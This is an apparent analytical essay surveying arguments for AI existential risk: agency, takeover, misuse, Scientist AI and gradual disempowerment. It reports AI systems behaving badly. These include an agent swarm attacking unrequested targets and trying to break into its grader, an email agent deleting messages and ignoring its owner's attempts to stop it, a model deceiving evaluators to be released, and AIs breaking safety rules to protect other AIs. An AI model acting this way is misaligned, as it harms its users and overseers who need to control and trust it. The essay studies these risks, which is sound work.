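Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), starts from an actual event in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to break into the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

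Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs a competitor of OpenAI, but he does not treat the incident as one company's failure, and says that similar, less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

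This argument starts from documented facts and doesn't require superintelligence. But the damage Amodei describes would fall short of some definitions of catastrophe. Carlsmith sets his threshold at $1 trillion in damage and Sotala at ten million deaths. A botnet that shut down hospitals, payments and power supplies might pass either threshold, depending on how quickly people could restore them. Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing as AI becomes more powerful, so the worst outcomes still depend on further progress. He is also alarmed that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which is one of the traditional routes to superintelligence.

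### When nobody is competent

Most stories about an AI takeover assume that people would put up a decent defence, so the attacker has to be extremely capable. Kendiukhov drops that assumption in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, published in March 2026. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, but the AIs in the essay are only slightly better than humans in the fields that matter. They can do original science, but they cannot rapidly improve themselves or outwit everyone.

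In Kendiukhov's main example, AIs that are not superintelligent work with human sympathisers on a lethal virus. Progress is slow and takes many experiments, and some of the work appears on public blogs and forums. The people who are worried can't stop it, and those who could are busy with other things, are helping the project, or have heard from an interested party that the danger is exaggerated. Where people help knowingly, this is partly a case of misuse. But the AIs also have bad goals of their own, which people could recognise without superhuman insight.

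Kendiukhov supports this with mistakes that leading AI companies have made. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of a model's training reward. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and found out only after training had finished. The director of alignment in Meta's superintelligence group connected an AI agent to her email account. It started deleting messages and ignored her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer. Kendiukhov extrapolates from cases like these to governments that order companies to turn off safety measures, and companies that reject a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%.

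The mistakes show that experts can be careless with systems that seem harmless. They are weaker evidence about what governments would do once people started dying. Kendiukhov expects officials to play down even deaths. This is possible, but the carelessness would have to last through a long series of increasingly obvious warnings. Kendiukhov also doesn't see low competence as a reason to stop worrying about superintelligence, which, according to the essay, will kill people if they survive long enough to build it.

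### From catastrophe to extinction

The same reply applies to all these routes. A system that is not superintelligent makes mistakes, so people can notice it, and they can fight it because it does not start with control of armies, factories or power stations. Once they have regained control, they can find out what went wrong and train the next system differently. A terrible catastrophe could still happen, but extinction would require the AI to reach everyone, including people in remote places. Permanent disempowerment would require the AI to defeat every later attempt to regain control, including attempts by people with better AI.

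A reader of Kendiukhov's essay adds in a reply that such catastrophes may limit themselves. AI development depends on chip factories, research laboratories and a lot of electricity. Without rapid self-improvement, many disasters would be large enough to disrupt them but too small to kill everyone. For instance, bots might become very good at hacking but remain bad at writing secure code. Scams, viruses and worthless text would fill the internet until it was almost unusable. People would return to paper and ink, and chip production and large-scale AI research would mostly stop.

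Sotala describes how the opposite could happen. A catastrophe could weaken institutions and make it harder for countries to plan and cooperate, leaving them with a weaker defence against the next out-of-control AI. Whether a disaster makes a second one more or less likely depends on what it destroys. A pandemic kills people but leaves data centres standing, while a collapse of the internet harms people and also deprives AI developers of much of what they need. So the argument from catastrophe to extinction requires an additional premise, that the first disaster damages human defences more than AI development.

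Karnofsky himself observes that civilisation survived two world wars without seeming to come close to collapse, which gives the reply some support. He concludes that anyone who worries about speculative technologies should focus on the very largest dangers, and he thinks a hostile population of AIs as large as humanity is one of them. He expects some warning signs but compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

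People also have to be willing to correct an AI. A cautious company might stop work on a dangerous system while a less cautious one carried on. Whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back when something looks wrong, as Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The reply is therefore strongest against a single AI that attacks openly and early. It is much weaker if AIs are spread throughout the economy, because switching them off would itself be a disaster.

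### Why MIRI keeps the premise

MIRI could argue that AI is dangerous even without superintelligence, but chooses not to. Its first reason is that it doesn't expect AI to stay near the human level for long. In Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. MIRI also points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. People can also give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips, while evolution could not enlarge the human brain so easily. AI that helped to improve AI would speed up progress further.

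Go may not be typical. Chess programs were comparable to human players in the 1960s but took about 40 years to become clearly superhuman. Even in Go, the period is longer if counted from the first respectable programs, in about 2009, to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. How long AI spends near the human level depends on the task and on which humans it is compared with.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a public discussion of MIRI's essay that a period of about three years with AI near human level would make a takeover roughly a third as likely. He expected that people would see how powerful AI had become, and that they could study misaligned systems directly and test ways to correct them. They could also use human-level AIs to do safety research and to guard against stronger systems that they did not trust. Shlegeris still puts the chance of an AI takeover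 at about 35%, but he objects that MIRI's argument passes over the period in which people would have their best opportunity to prevent one.

MIRI's second reason is that a slow approach to superintelligence may not help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, compared it to raising a dragon in a city. The owners can learn a lot while the dragon is small, but one day it will be strong enough to burn the city down, and what they have learned then has to work the first time, whether the dragon took a day or a decade to grow. Suppose that 24 things change when an AI becomes able to take over. Developers might have seen early signs of 12 and worked out another 6 in advance, but the remaining 6 would still surprise them.

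Shlegeris agrees that no test can remove all the risk, but disputes that the lessons will probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, although nobody tested it there. To show that safety methods would break down, Yudkowsky has to say which of the changes would break them, and why. The most worrying candidate is deception, because an AI that is already hostile and knows it is too weak to win has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough. People can learn very little from its good behaviour.

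MIRI itself cites some early evidence on this. In a January 2024 experiment, Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them secret in evaluations and reasoned incompetently about when to lie to get itself released. MIRI worries that clumsy attempts like these lead some observers to conclude that deception is not a threat. But they also show that at least one of the most dangerous problems appears while AI is too weak to do much harm, as Shlegeris's argument requires. The three years would help only if people looked for such signs and acted on them.

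### How close is superintelligence?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will adapt more slowly. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones.

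AI that was better than top experts at virtually everything would be close to superintelligence, although the definition requires it to exceed them greatly. The premise is therefore much less remote than when Bostrom defined the term in 1998. Some doubts about it are more reassuring than others. If AI stays weak at open-ended work, it will also be worse at planning a takeover, which is a very open-ended task. Slow organisations are less reassuring. They may delay new medicines and new ways of working, but they would also delay defences, and an AI can attack a computer network without waiting for anyone to reorganise.

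The forecasts also affect how long people would have to learn from weaker systems. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI could go from matching the best AI researchers to surpassing experts in almost every field within about a year, far less than the three years in Shlegeris's argument. If progress on open-ended tasks is slower, people will have longer to study and correct AI near the human level, but they will also be exposed for longer to whatever harm it can do.

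## Does AI have to act on goals of its own?

Agency is the hardest of the three assumptions to drop. The standard argument doesn't need consciousness, and large numbers of AI systems or a few dangerous skills can partly make up for a lack of superintelligence. But instrumental convergence is about how a system chooses means to an end, so it doesn't apply to a system that makes no such choices. For example, a translation program might work better with more computing power, but it won't try to get more.

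The goals do not have to come from the machine. People gave Russell's robot its goal of fetching coffee, and it still had a reason to disable a person. Carlsmith likewise counts a system as an agentic planner even if it plans only when someone gives it a task and otherwise has no aims. An AI that plans faithfully on behalf of a terrorist therefore has agency without being misaligned. A case for danger can drop the assumption that the machine has unintended goals and still assume that it plans. It can also drop both assumptions, but it loses far more by doing so.

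### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith's argument is about systems that combine three properties: *advanced capability* at some tasks that bring power, *agentic planning*, and the *strategic awareness* to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people. A system can have some of these properties without the others. A self-driving car plans its route, but its model of the world probably doesn't cover its own computing power or the people who could switch it off. A language model may write an excellent business plan, but that isn't agentic planning unless the system writes it to advance an objective. A system limited to answering questions could still plan agentically by choosing its answers for their effects.

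Systems that lack agency can also form an agent when combined. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates the work of its chief executive. One system predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of people would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for other systems. The combined system aims to raise the company's earnings even though none of its parts does, so inspecting each part for goals would not reveal this one.

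Developers might build planners because they are useful, or end up with them by accident. Carlsmith adds that training a planner may be the most efficient way to get a system that learns new tasks from little data, but he puts most weight on usefulness. Linch, in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, gives the example of a drone that identifies targets superbly but has to wait for a slow human to direct each action. An army will often prefer a drone that makes its own plans. Similarly, an AI that runs a factory is more useful than one that only advises on how to run it.

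Carlsmith is cautious about this reasoning. People have assumed before that a machine will need the same abilities humans use to do a task, and he thinks they have often been wrong. He would be substantially reassured if agents turned out not to be especially useful.

### How goal-directed would useful AI be?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions the step from useful AI to dangerous goals, pointing out that "goal-directed" can mean several things. The most alarming is *utility maximisation*, which means always doing whatever scores best on one fixed scale of outcomes. A utility maximiser has a reason to control anything that affects its score, so even harmless goals can lead to conflict. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes, but they might still fight over the energy needed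 to make them.

No real system can do the calculations that perfect utility maximisation requires. Grace therefore calls real goal-directed systems "pseudo-agents" and places them on a rough scale. The scale has a thermostat at one end and, near the other, a system that upgrades your house, influences your culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Useful systems might be far less goal-directed than that. A household robot could consist of a huge number of rules of the form "if this, then that". It would tidy reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to get a tidy house.

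Grace adds several reasons to doubt that AI would move towards the dangerous end:

- Customers may not want it to. Employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.
- An agent that tries to make its preferences consistent may fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a conflict about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences still go round in a circle.
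- Short-term goals give little reason to seek power. Someone trying to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that Grace's objections either already have answers or no longer apply after a slight change to the argument for danger. Carlsmith's version of the argument supports them on this point, because it relies on planning and does not assume that AI maximises utility.

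Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, also argue that a system can fall well short of utility maximisation and still seek power. If an AI acts on a collection of competing habits, gathering power may be one of them, because training keeps habits that are useful. They also expect any AI that can do all intellectual work to be able to plan, because planning is a flexible way to deal with new situations. Humans are far from perfect maximisers, yet plausibly many would take control of the world if they could do it safely. Developers also have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals rather than short-term ones like "have fun tonight". An open-ended goal, such as "maximise pleasure", has no limit in time or space.

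These replies show that AI need not be a perfect maximiser to be dangerous. They don't show how strongly a useful AI would pursue power, and Grace is right that this is a question of degree. Nobody has measured what level of goal-directedness would lead to disaster, or how fast training and the market push systems towards that level.

There is some evidence that AI failures may not look like the pursuit of a goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's errors into bias, which is the error it repeats when it attempts the same task many times, and variance, which is the error that changes between attempts. They define *error-incoherence* as the share of error that comes from variance. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less in others, so scale alone seems unlikely to remove the problem. The researchers expect AI to cause occasional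 industrial accidents but think it less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

Variance between attempts doesn't rule out a coherent plan within one of them. A system might behave perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and carry out a careful theft in the other. If the theft counts as an error of 1 and every other run as 0, the average error is 0.01, so the bias squared is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099. This measure classes 99% of the error as incoherent, even though the theft followed a coherent plan. High variance is more reassuring about a danger that requires many systems to pursue the same goal for a long time.

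### A person supplies the plan

Carlsmith requires the AI itself to have all three properties. But a catastrophe might require only a capable AI, because a person could supply the planning and strategic awareness.

In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, someone gives a superintelligence the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In a modified version, the machine is extraordinarily good at the technical work but doesn't understand strategy. A person who wants power breaks the project into steps, decides what to do at critical moments, hides the work from the authorities and expands it when it succeeds. Humanity could lose control of its future in both cases, even though the machine in the modified version has no goals of its own.

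An intelligence agency might use an AI system that excels at hacking and propaganda to gain power. The system would break into foreign governments' networks and write the propaganda, while officers chose the targets and decided when to act and when to stay hidden. The system would not need to work out for itself that power is useful, because the officers would already know.

Stuxnet is a real example of this division of labour, though it involved no AI. The United States developed this computer worm to sabotage centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed while their operators saw normal readings. People had planned this deception in advance, and the operation required years of preparation and detailed intelligence. Stuxnet shows that a weapon doesn't need agency to do strategic damage. It is weak evidence that such a weapon could cause a catastrophe, because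 the damage was limited and took a state a great deal of skilled work. The case for danger assumes that AI would take over much of that work.

Grace gives a reason to think that a person with a capable tool could do nearly as well as an agent. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic may find cheaper groceries, but has little advantage in buying a house, because anyone can get out a calculator. Similarly, an agent should have its greatest advantage in fast, frequent tasks, while people with tools could keep up on large and important ones. Grace offers this as a reason to expect people to keep control, but it is also a reason to worry about what people might do with such tools, since planning an attack is a large and important task too.

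### Five objections

The person and the machine together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so a critic might say that this case still relies on agency. But Carlsmith counts nations, companies and other groups made up largely of people as human. The distinction between human and AI agency also matters in practice. Police can investigate conspirators because they have to communicate, buy things and trust one another, but finding a hidden goal inside a neural network is an unsolved scientific problem. This answers the objection but makes the threat smaller, because one person can direct only so many systems, a limit autonomous agents don't have.

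Another objection is that autonomous agents would be more dangerous in the long run. This may well be right, but misuse can be catastrophic even if it isn't the worst danger. Defenders of the case often add that misuse deserves priority because it will come first, while AI is capable but not yet agentic. This argument has become less convincing because AI's agentic abilities have grown alongside its other abilities.

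The objection about *dual-use technology*, meaning technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, is harder to answer. Nuclear physics and microbiology are already dangerous in the wrong hands, and AI without agency may be just one more example. One reply is that AI is unusually broad, since the same system could help with propaganda, hacking and weapons research, while a bomb only destroys. AI is also easy to copy, unlike a nuclear arsenal, and it keeps improving. But computer viruses are easy to copy too, and the other differences are of degree. They justify stricter control of access, but they don't make AI a new kind of threat.

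Solving alignment would not also solve misuse, because an AI aligned with its user does what the user wants, and the user may want to cause harm. Some people expect otherwise because controlling an AI with its own goals seems harder than controlling a passive one. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that would-be dictators cannot carry out their plans with an AI that doesn't reliably obey them. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They think alignment could in principle avoid this effect, but they also call for protection against manipulated inputs, methods for controlling AI and, above all, good governance.

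The last objection is that humanity could recover from a catastrophe caused by people misusing AI. The reply is that if one person permanently ruled everyone else, humanity would have lost its future even though people survived. That would fit the definition of existential catastrophe, but the reply assumes that the rule would be permanent. A dictator grows old, makes mistakes and depends on collaborators who may turn against him. An AI that could keep the regime going without him would need the planning and strategic awareness that this case was supposed to do without. The reply works better for extinction, because if a pathogen killed everyone, the loss would be permanent however soon its makers lost control.

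### What the machine no longer does

An AI without agency is not an opponent. Stuxnet, for example, could not change its methods when security researchers worked out what it did. Carlsmith considers pathogens and computer viruses a closer comparison to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination, because they spread by copying themselves. But they don't study the people fighting them or behave well until it is safe to attack. Misuse still involves an adversary, because human conspirators do both, but they act at human speed and have human needs.

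Without the claim that AI has goals of its own, the case for AI danger also loses its main reason for alignment research. Carlsmith calls unintended behaviour misaligned only when it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI that is trying to make money on the stock market and misjudges a share price has failed but is not misaligned. If a system has no objectives, every failure comes from the quality of its work or from the people using it. Testing, security and access controls can reduce both kinds of failure without giving the machine the right values. To justify alignment research, a researcher therefore has to show that AI systems have objectives.

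### Scientist AI as a test

If agency is behind so much of the danger, one solution would be to build highly capable AI without it. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to work on this. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, which they call "Scientist AI". They argue that dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and *affordances*, which are the ways a system can act on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has no affordances. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference about how things turn out.

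The authors argue that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence, have no goals, and do nothing except estimate probabilities. One part of it, the world model, generates theories that might explain the available data *D*. Another part, the inference machine, takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y* and estimates how likely the answer is by averaging over the theories *T*:

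P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

The system gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one gives an 80% chance that a proposed action will do serious harm while the other gives zero. The system should report 40%, whereas an ordinary network might rely on the second theory alone and rate the action as safe. The system would therefore be useful as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the probability of harm is too high.

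*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training might keep a predictor from acquiring goals. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that the system learns to explain people's statements instead of imitating the people who make them. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could account for some AI behaviour that doesn't help with a user's task, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AIs. Training would also never reward a prediction for what happens after people act on it. For example, the predictor could forecast that its answer would swing an election, but it would not be rewarded for that effect.

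The paper proves that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. If all possible predictors are sorted into bands by how well they do on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make them at most a thousand times more common, the risk would be no more than one in a million. The paper gives reasons to expect both numbers to be small. Serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, which should make *R* tiny, and nothing in training rewards such coordination, which should keep *C* small. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a working system, so the proof gives conditions for safety without establishing that they hold.

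Even if all of this is true, people could still misuse Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that someone could ask it to help design a biological weapon or the propaganda most likely to suppress an opposition movement. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues propose that another copy of the system check each question and answer for danger. That would stop customers who use the system through a company's website, but not a government or a thief who had the system itself and could remove the check.

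The 2026 safety proof explicitly excludes misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is now working on agentic extensions, so even the leading project to build AI without agency expects people to want some agency. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio had listed intentional misuse among the dangers that the research would help to reduce. The research could still do this if companies used the predictor to police their own agents. But Bengio doesn't think a technical solution is enough. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero has appointed a prominent board partly because of that risk.

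Scientist AI would therefore remove the danger of a machine turning against its users, but people could still use it to harm others, as expected from the modified paperclip case. Little separates the two cases, since a person could restore the agency with a simple program that repeats questions.

### Agents already on the market

In 2022 Grace described what the world might look like if her doubts about goal-directed AI were right. Most demand would be for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into text or a picture without pursuing a goal, and agents at least as capable as humans would be a small part of the economy. Companies have since moved toward building agents. Bengio said in January 2025 that they were investing heavily in agents because that was where they could "make the fast buck". A year later, Fortune reports, he said agentic abilities had grown exponentially, and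 he worried that more autonomous systems would be harder to predict and understand.

The claim that people will build AI that plans towards goals is therefore no longer mainly a forecast. Philosophers still disagree about whether such systems literally have beliefs, desires and intentions, and at least one of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne holds that today's language models do. Carlsmith's conditions don't depend on the answer, because they require only that planning explains a system's behaviour well enough to predict it. A coding agent that breaks a task into steps, tries them and revises its plan meets that requirement.

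Grace's other prediction is harder to judge. She imagined AI systems that would try to make Walmart profitable as a good manager would, with strategies and forecasts but no scheme to control everyone's minds. Most agents seem to be like this, though the swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was not. How strongly agents pursue power may also depend on how people treat them. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an AI has more reason to protect itself if people constantly destroy AIs like it, replace them with better models and frustrate their goals. AI companies already retire old models routinely and have good commercial reasons to continue.

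## Can many smaller harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Almost every route to catastrophe described so far involves an attacker, either an AI that seeks power or a person who uses AI as a weapon. Two other arguments don't require one. In the first, harms that already worry people, such as disinformation, hacking and lost jobs, weaken society until it cannot survive a shock. In the second, AI takes over people's work because it is better and cheaper, and institutions that no longer need people gradually stop serving them, even if nothing breaks down.

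Both arguments conclude that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and a catastrophe is existential only if its damage is permanent. Societies have survived plagues, depressions and world wars, so anyone making either argument has to explain why people would fail to notice the trouble or to recover from it.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses:

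- On the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or causes a decline from which humanity can't recover. The usual example is a superintelligence that takes control.
- On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

She compares the second to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas makes little difference but the total may change the climate irreversibly.

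Kasirzadeh draws her account of the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. A small disturbance spreads through the system, as when other trading programs react to one program's error. The effects can then grow, as when the failure of one power station overloads others. Past some threshold the whole system changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. Kasirzadeh applies this to the economy, politics and the military. For instance, a government might increase surveillance and respond to citizens' resistance with still more, which weakens democratic institutions further.

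Her scenario, set in 2040, is called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into smart refrigerators and mirrors and assemble them into botnets, while private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets, and people riot. Because nobody trusts the news or the authorities, attempts to restore order fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

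Each of these links is familiar, but the scenario doesn't quite illustrate the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently weakened society. Simultaneous attacks on the grids of three continents are an enormous shock that would be a disaster even for a healthy society. She also doesn't say where the critical threshold lies, so it's hard to tell whether a society is approaching it or has problems it will recover from.

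The hypothesis is meant to resolve a dispute between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction. In a 2023 interview, Hinton said that his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, this division is a mistake, because work against disinformation or mass surveillance also helps keep society strong enough to survive a crisis. People who worry about extinction therefore have a reason to support that work. The two groups could still disagree about how to spend a limited budget, because the hypothesis doesn't specify which present harms contribute most to a collapse. Kasirzadeh says that not all of them have existential implications.

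### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. But these systems also can't run without people, and the authors think this dependence matters more than it seems. Even a dictator needs human police officers, who can refuse orders. The dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

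| | Why it has needed people | What could change if AI replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do most of the work and spend what they earn | Companies no longer depend on human workers or customers |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so those that ruin their followers tend to die out | Ideas that are bad for people can spread from machine to machine |
| State | Citizens pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army | Governments live on AI profits and keep order with machines |

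The evidence is best for the state. Political scientists have long studied *rentier states*, whose governments live largely on oil revenue or other income from abroad. Such governments are more independent of their citizens because they depend less on taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. But they still need human soldiers and officials, so they show only the beginning of the process.

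Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from culture. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into "Sydney", a moody and manipulative character. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and models from other companies now slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. The character did little harm, but it is a cultural pattern that machines reproduce easily.

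The process needs no AI that seeks power. It could go like this:

1. A company gives work to AI because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow.
2. Companies and individuals stop investing in skills that AI will soon have, so people fall further behind.
3. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and what people want has less influence on what companies produce.
4. Governments get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so it costs them less to ignore voters.
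5. AI companies spend some of their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes it harder to pass laws that would slow the process.
6. Governments may pay everyone an income to make up for lost wages, but then people depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them.

In this argument, competition replaces the hostile AI of the standard argument as the reason people lose control. Suppose a company sells a service for $100 that costs $96 to provide, including $5 for people who check the AI's work. A rival that drops the checks can charge $95 and still make $4. The first company must then drop its own checks, match the rival's price and lose $1 on every sale, or lose its customers. Nobody in this example wants people to lose control, and each AI does what its owner asks.

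A law requiring the checks would solve this problem within one country. But that country might fall behind countries without such a law, so Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless governments cooperate.

They describe two possible results. In *relative disempowerment*, people are comfortable and perhaps richer than ever, but have little say over where society is going. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction. Relative disempowerment wouldn't, but if it were permanent, humanity would have lost the ability to choose its own future.

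### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The researcher Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can receive an income without working. Some own companies and other assets, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax them. Few people own much, so Davidson expects a severe concentration of wealth, but he doesn't see how that would disempower everyone.

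Davidson has the same doubt about politics. Perhaps dozens of people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the US and China. If their AIs were honest, these people would learn that they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to agree on how to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

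Kulveit replied below the post that people can own or command something on paper without controlling it. Officials have collected customs for the English crown since about the 13th century. The king once had a lot of say over how the money was spent, and now he has almost none, though they still collect it in his name. Kulveit expects AIs in government to serve the institution, whoever is nominally in charge. Another participant pointed out that English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. The history supports Kulveit's claim that formal power can become empty, but it is a poor example of people losing power without noticing.

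They also disagree about whether the argument needs misaligned AI. Davidson thinks the convincing versions either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. Kulveit answers that this depends on what alignment means. He agrees that alignment would prevent the problem if it means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But his version doesn't require AI that departs from its developer's wishes, because he thinks an AI that does what its developer wants, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, could still contribute to gradual disempowerment.

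Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, whose AIs don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned. To keep up with everyone, people have to use AIs that give them a little of what they want and spend more than 99% of the resources on worthless goals of their own. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them, companies stop selling honest ones, and people adopt ideologies in which none of this is a loss. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such large changes unlikely.

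If he is right, gradual disempowerment is mainly a way for a small elite to gain power without planning a coup. Most people would lose their influence in either case. Whether the loss would be existential then depends on how long the elite could keep power, as it does with a dictator who seizes power by misusing AI.

### Would people notice and recover?

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that each step towards an existential catastrophe needs its own evidence, including the last one, in which recovery fails. Evidence that AI could cause a global disaster isn't evidence that it could cause extinction. Handing decisions to AI doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment either, because people may keep the right to overrule it, alternatives to it, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

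Kasirzadeh's hypothesis does badly on this test. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected. Her example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would last, and the world economy recovered from the pandemic.

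In her scenario, long blackouts would also curb these harms by shutting down many of the data centres that run the surveillance, automated trading and propaganda. The collapse would be permanent only if a decisive event, such as a nuclear war or an outbreak of one of the engineered pathogens, prevented the survivors from rebuilding. The accumulated harms would make such an event more likely and leave people less able to respond. But this supports a more modest claim, which Kasirzadeh calls accumulative *catastrophic* risk, better than it supports the existential one.

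Gradual disempowerment has no such brake, since the data centres keep running and the economy may grow quickly. It also removes the usual means of recovery. A strike has no force if the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons may be able to stop a revolt before it starts. People are therefore best able to stop the process early on, when they mostly see lower prices and better services, and have less power to stop it once the harm is obvious.

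*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes another way the process could become irreversible. Institutions treat human deliberation as a delay to avoid, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to make those decisions, and eventually they can't challenge the ones AI makes. This is plausible, but people can relearn a lost skill as long as somebody has the authority and a reason to teach it. Loss of skill alone would therefore slow recovery, and would make it impossible only if people had also lost power.

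Others expect people to intervene long before that. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, answered a question about extinction by AI with "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse. The AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues similarly argue that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until the economy was fully automated, and that humanity would have many chances to change course before then. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies that a superintelligence could get around the later chances by manipulating markets and public opinion.

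Kulveit and colleagues don't assume superintelligence, so they can't give that reply. They have to argue that people would pass each checkpoint willingly because they would benefit from it. Davidson answers that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, with AI's help. That is reassuring about harms that people can see and reverse, but much less so about a loss of bargaining power, which may not hurt them until somebody takes advantage of it.

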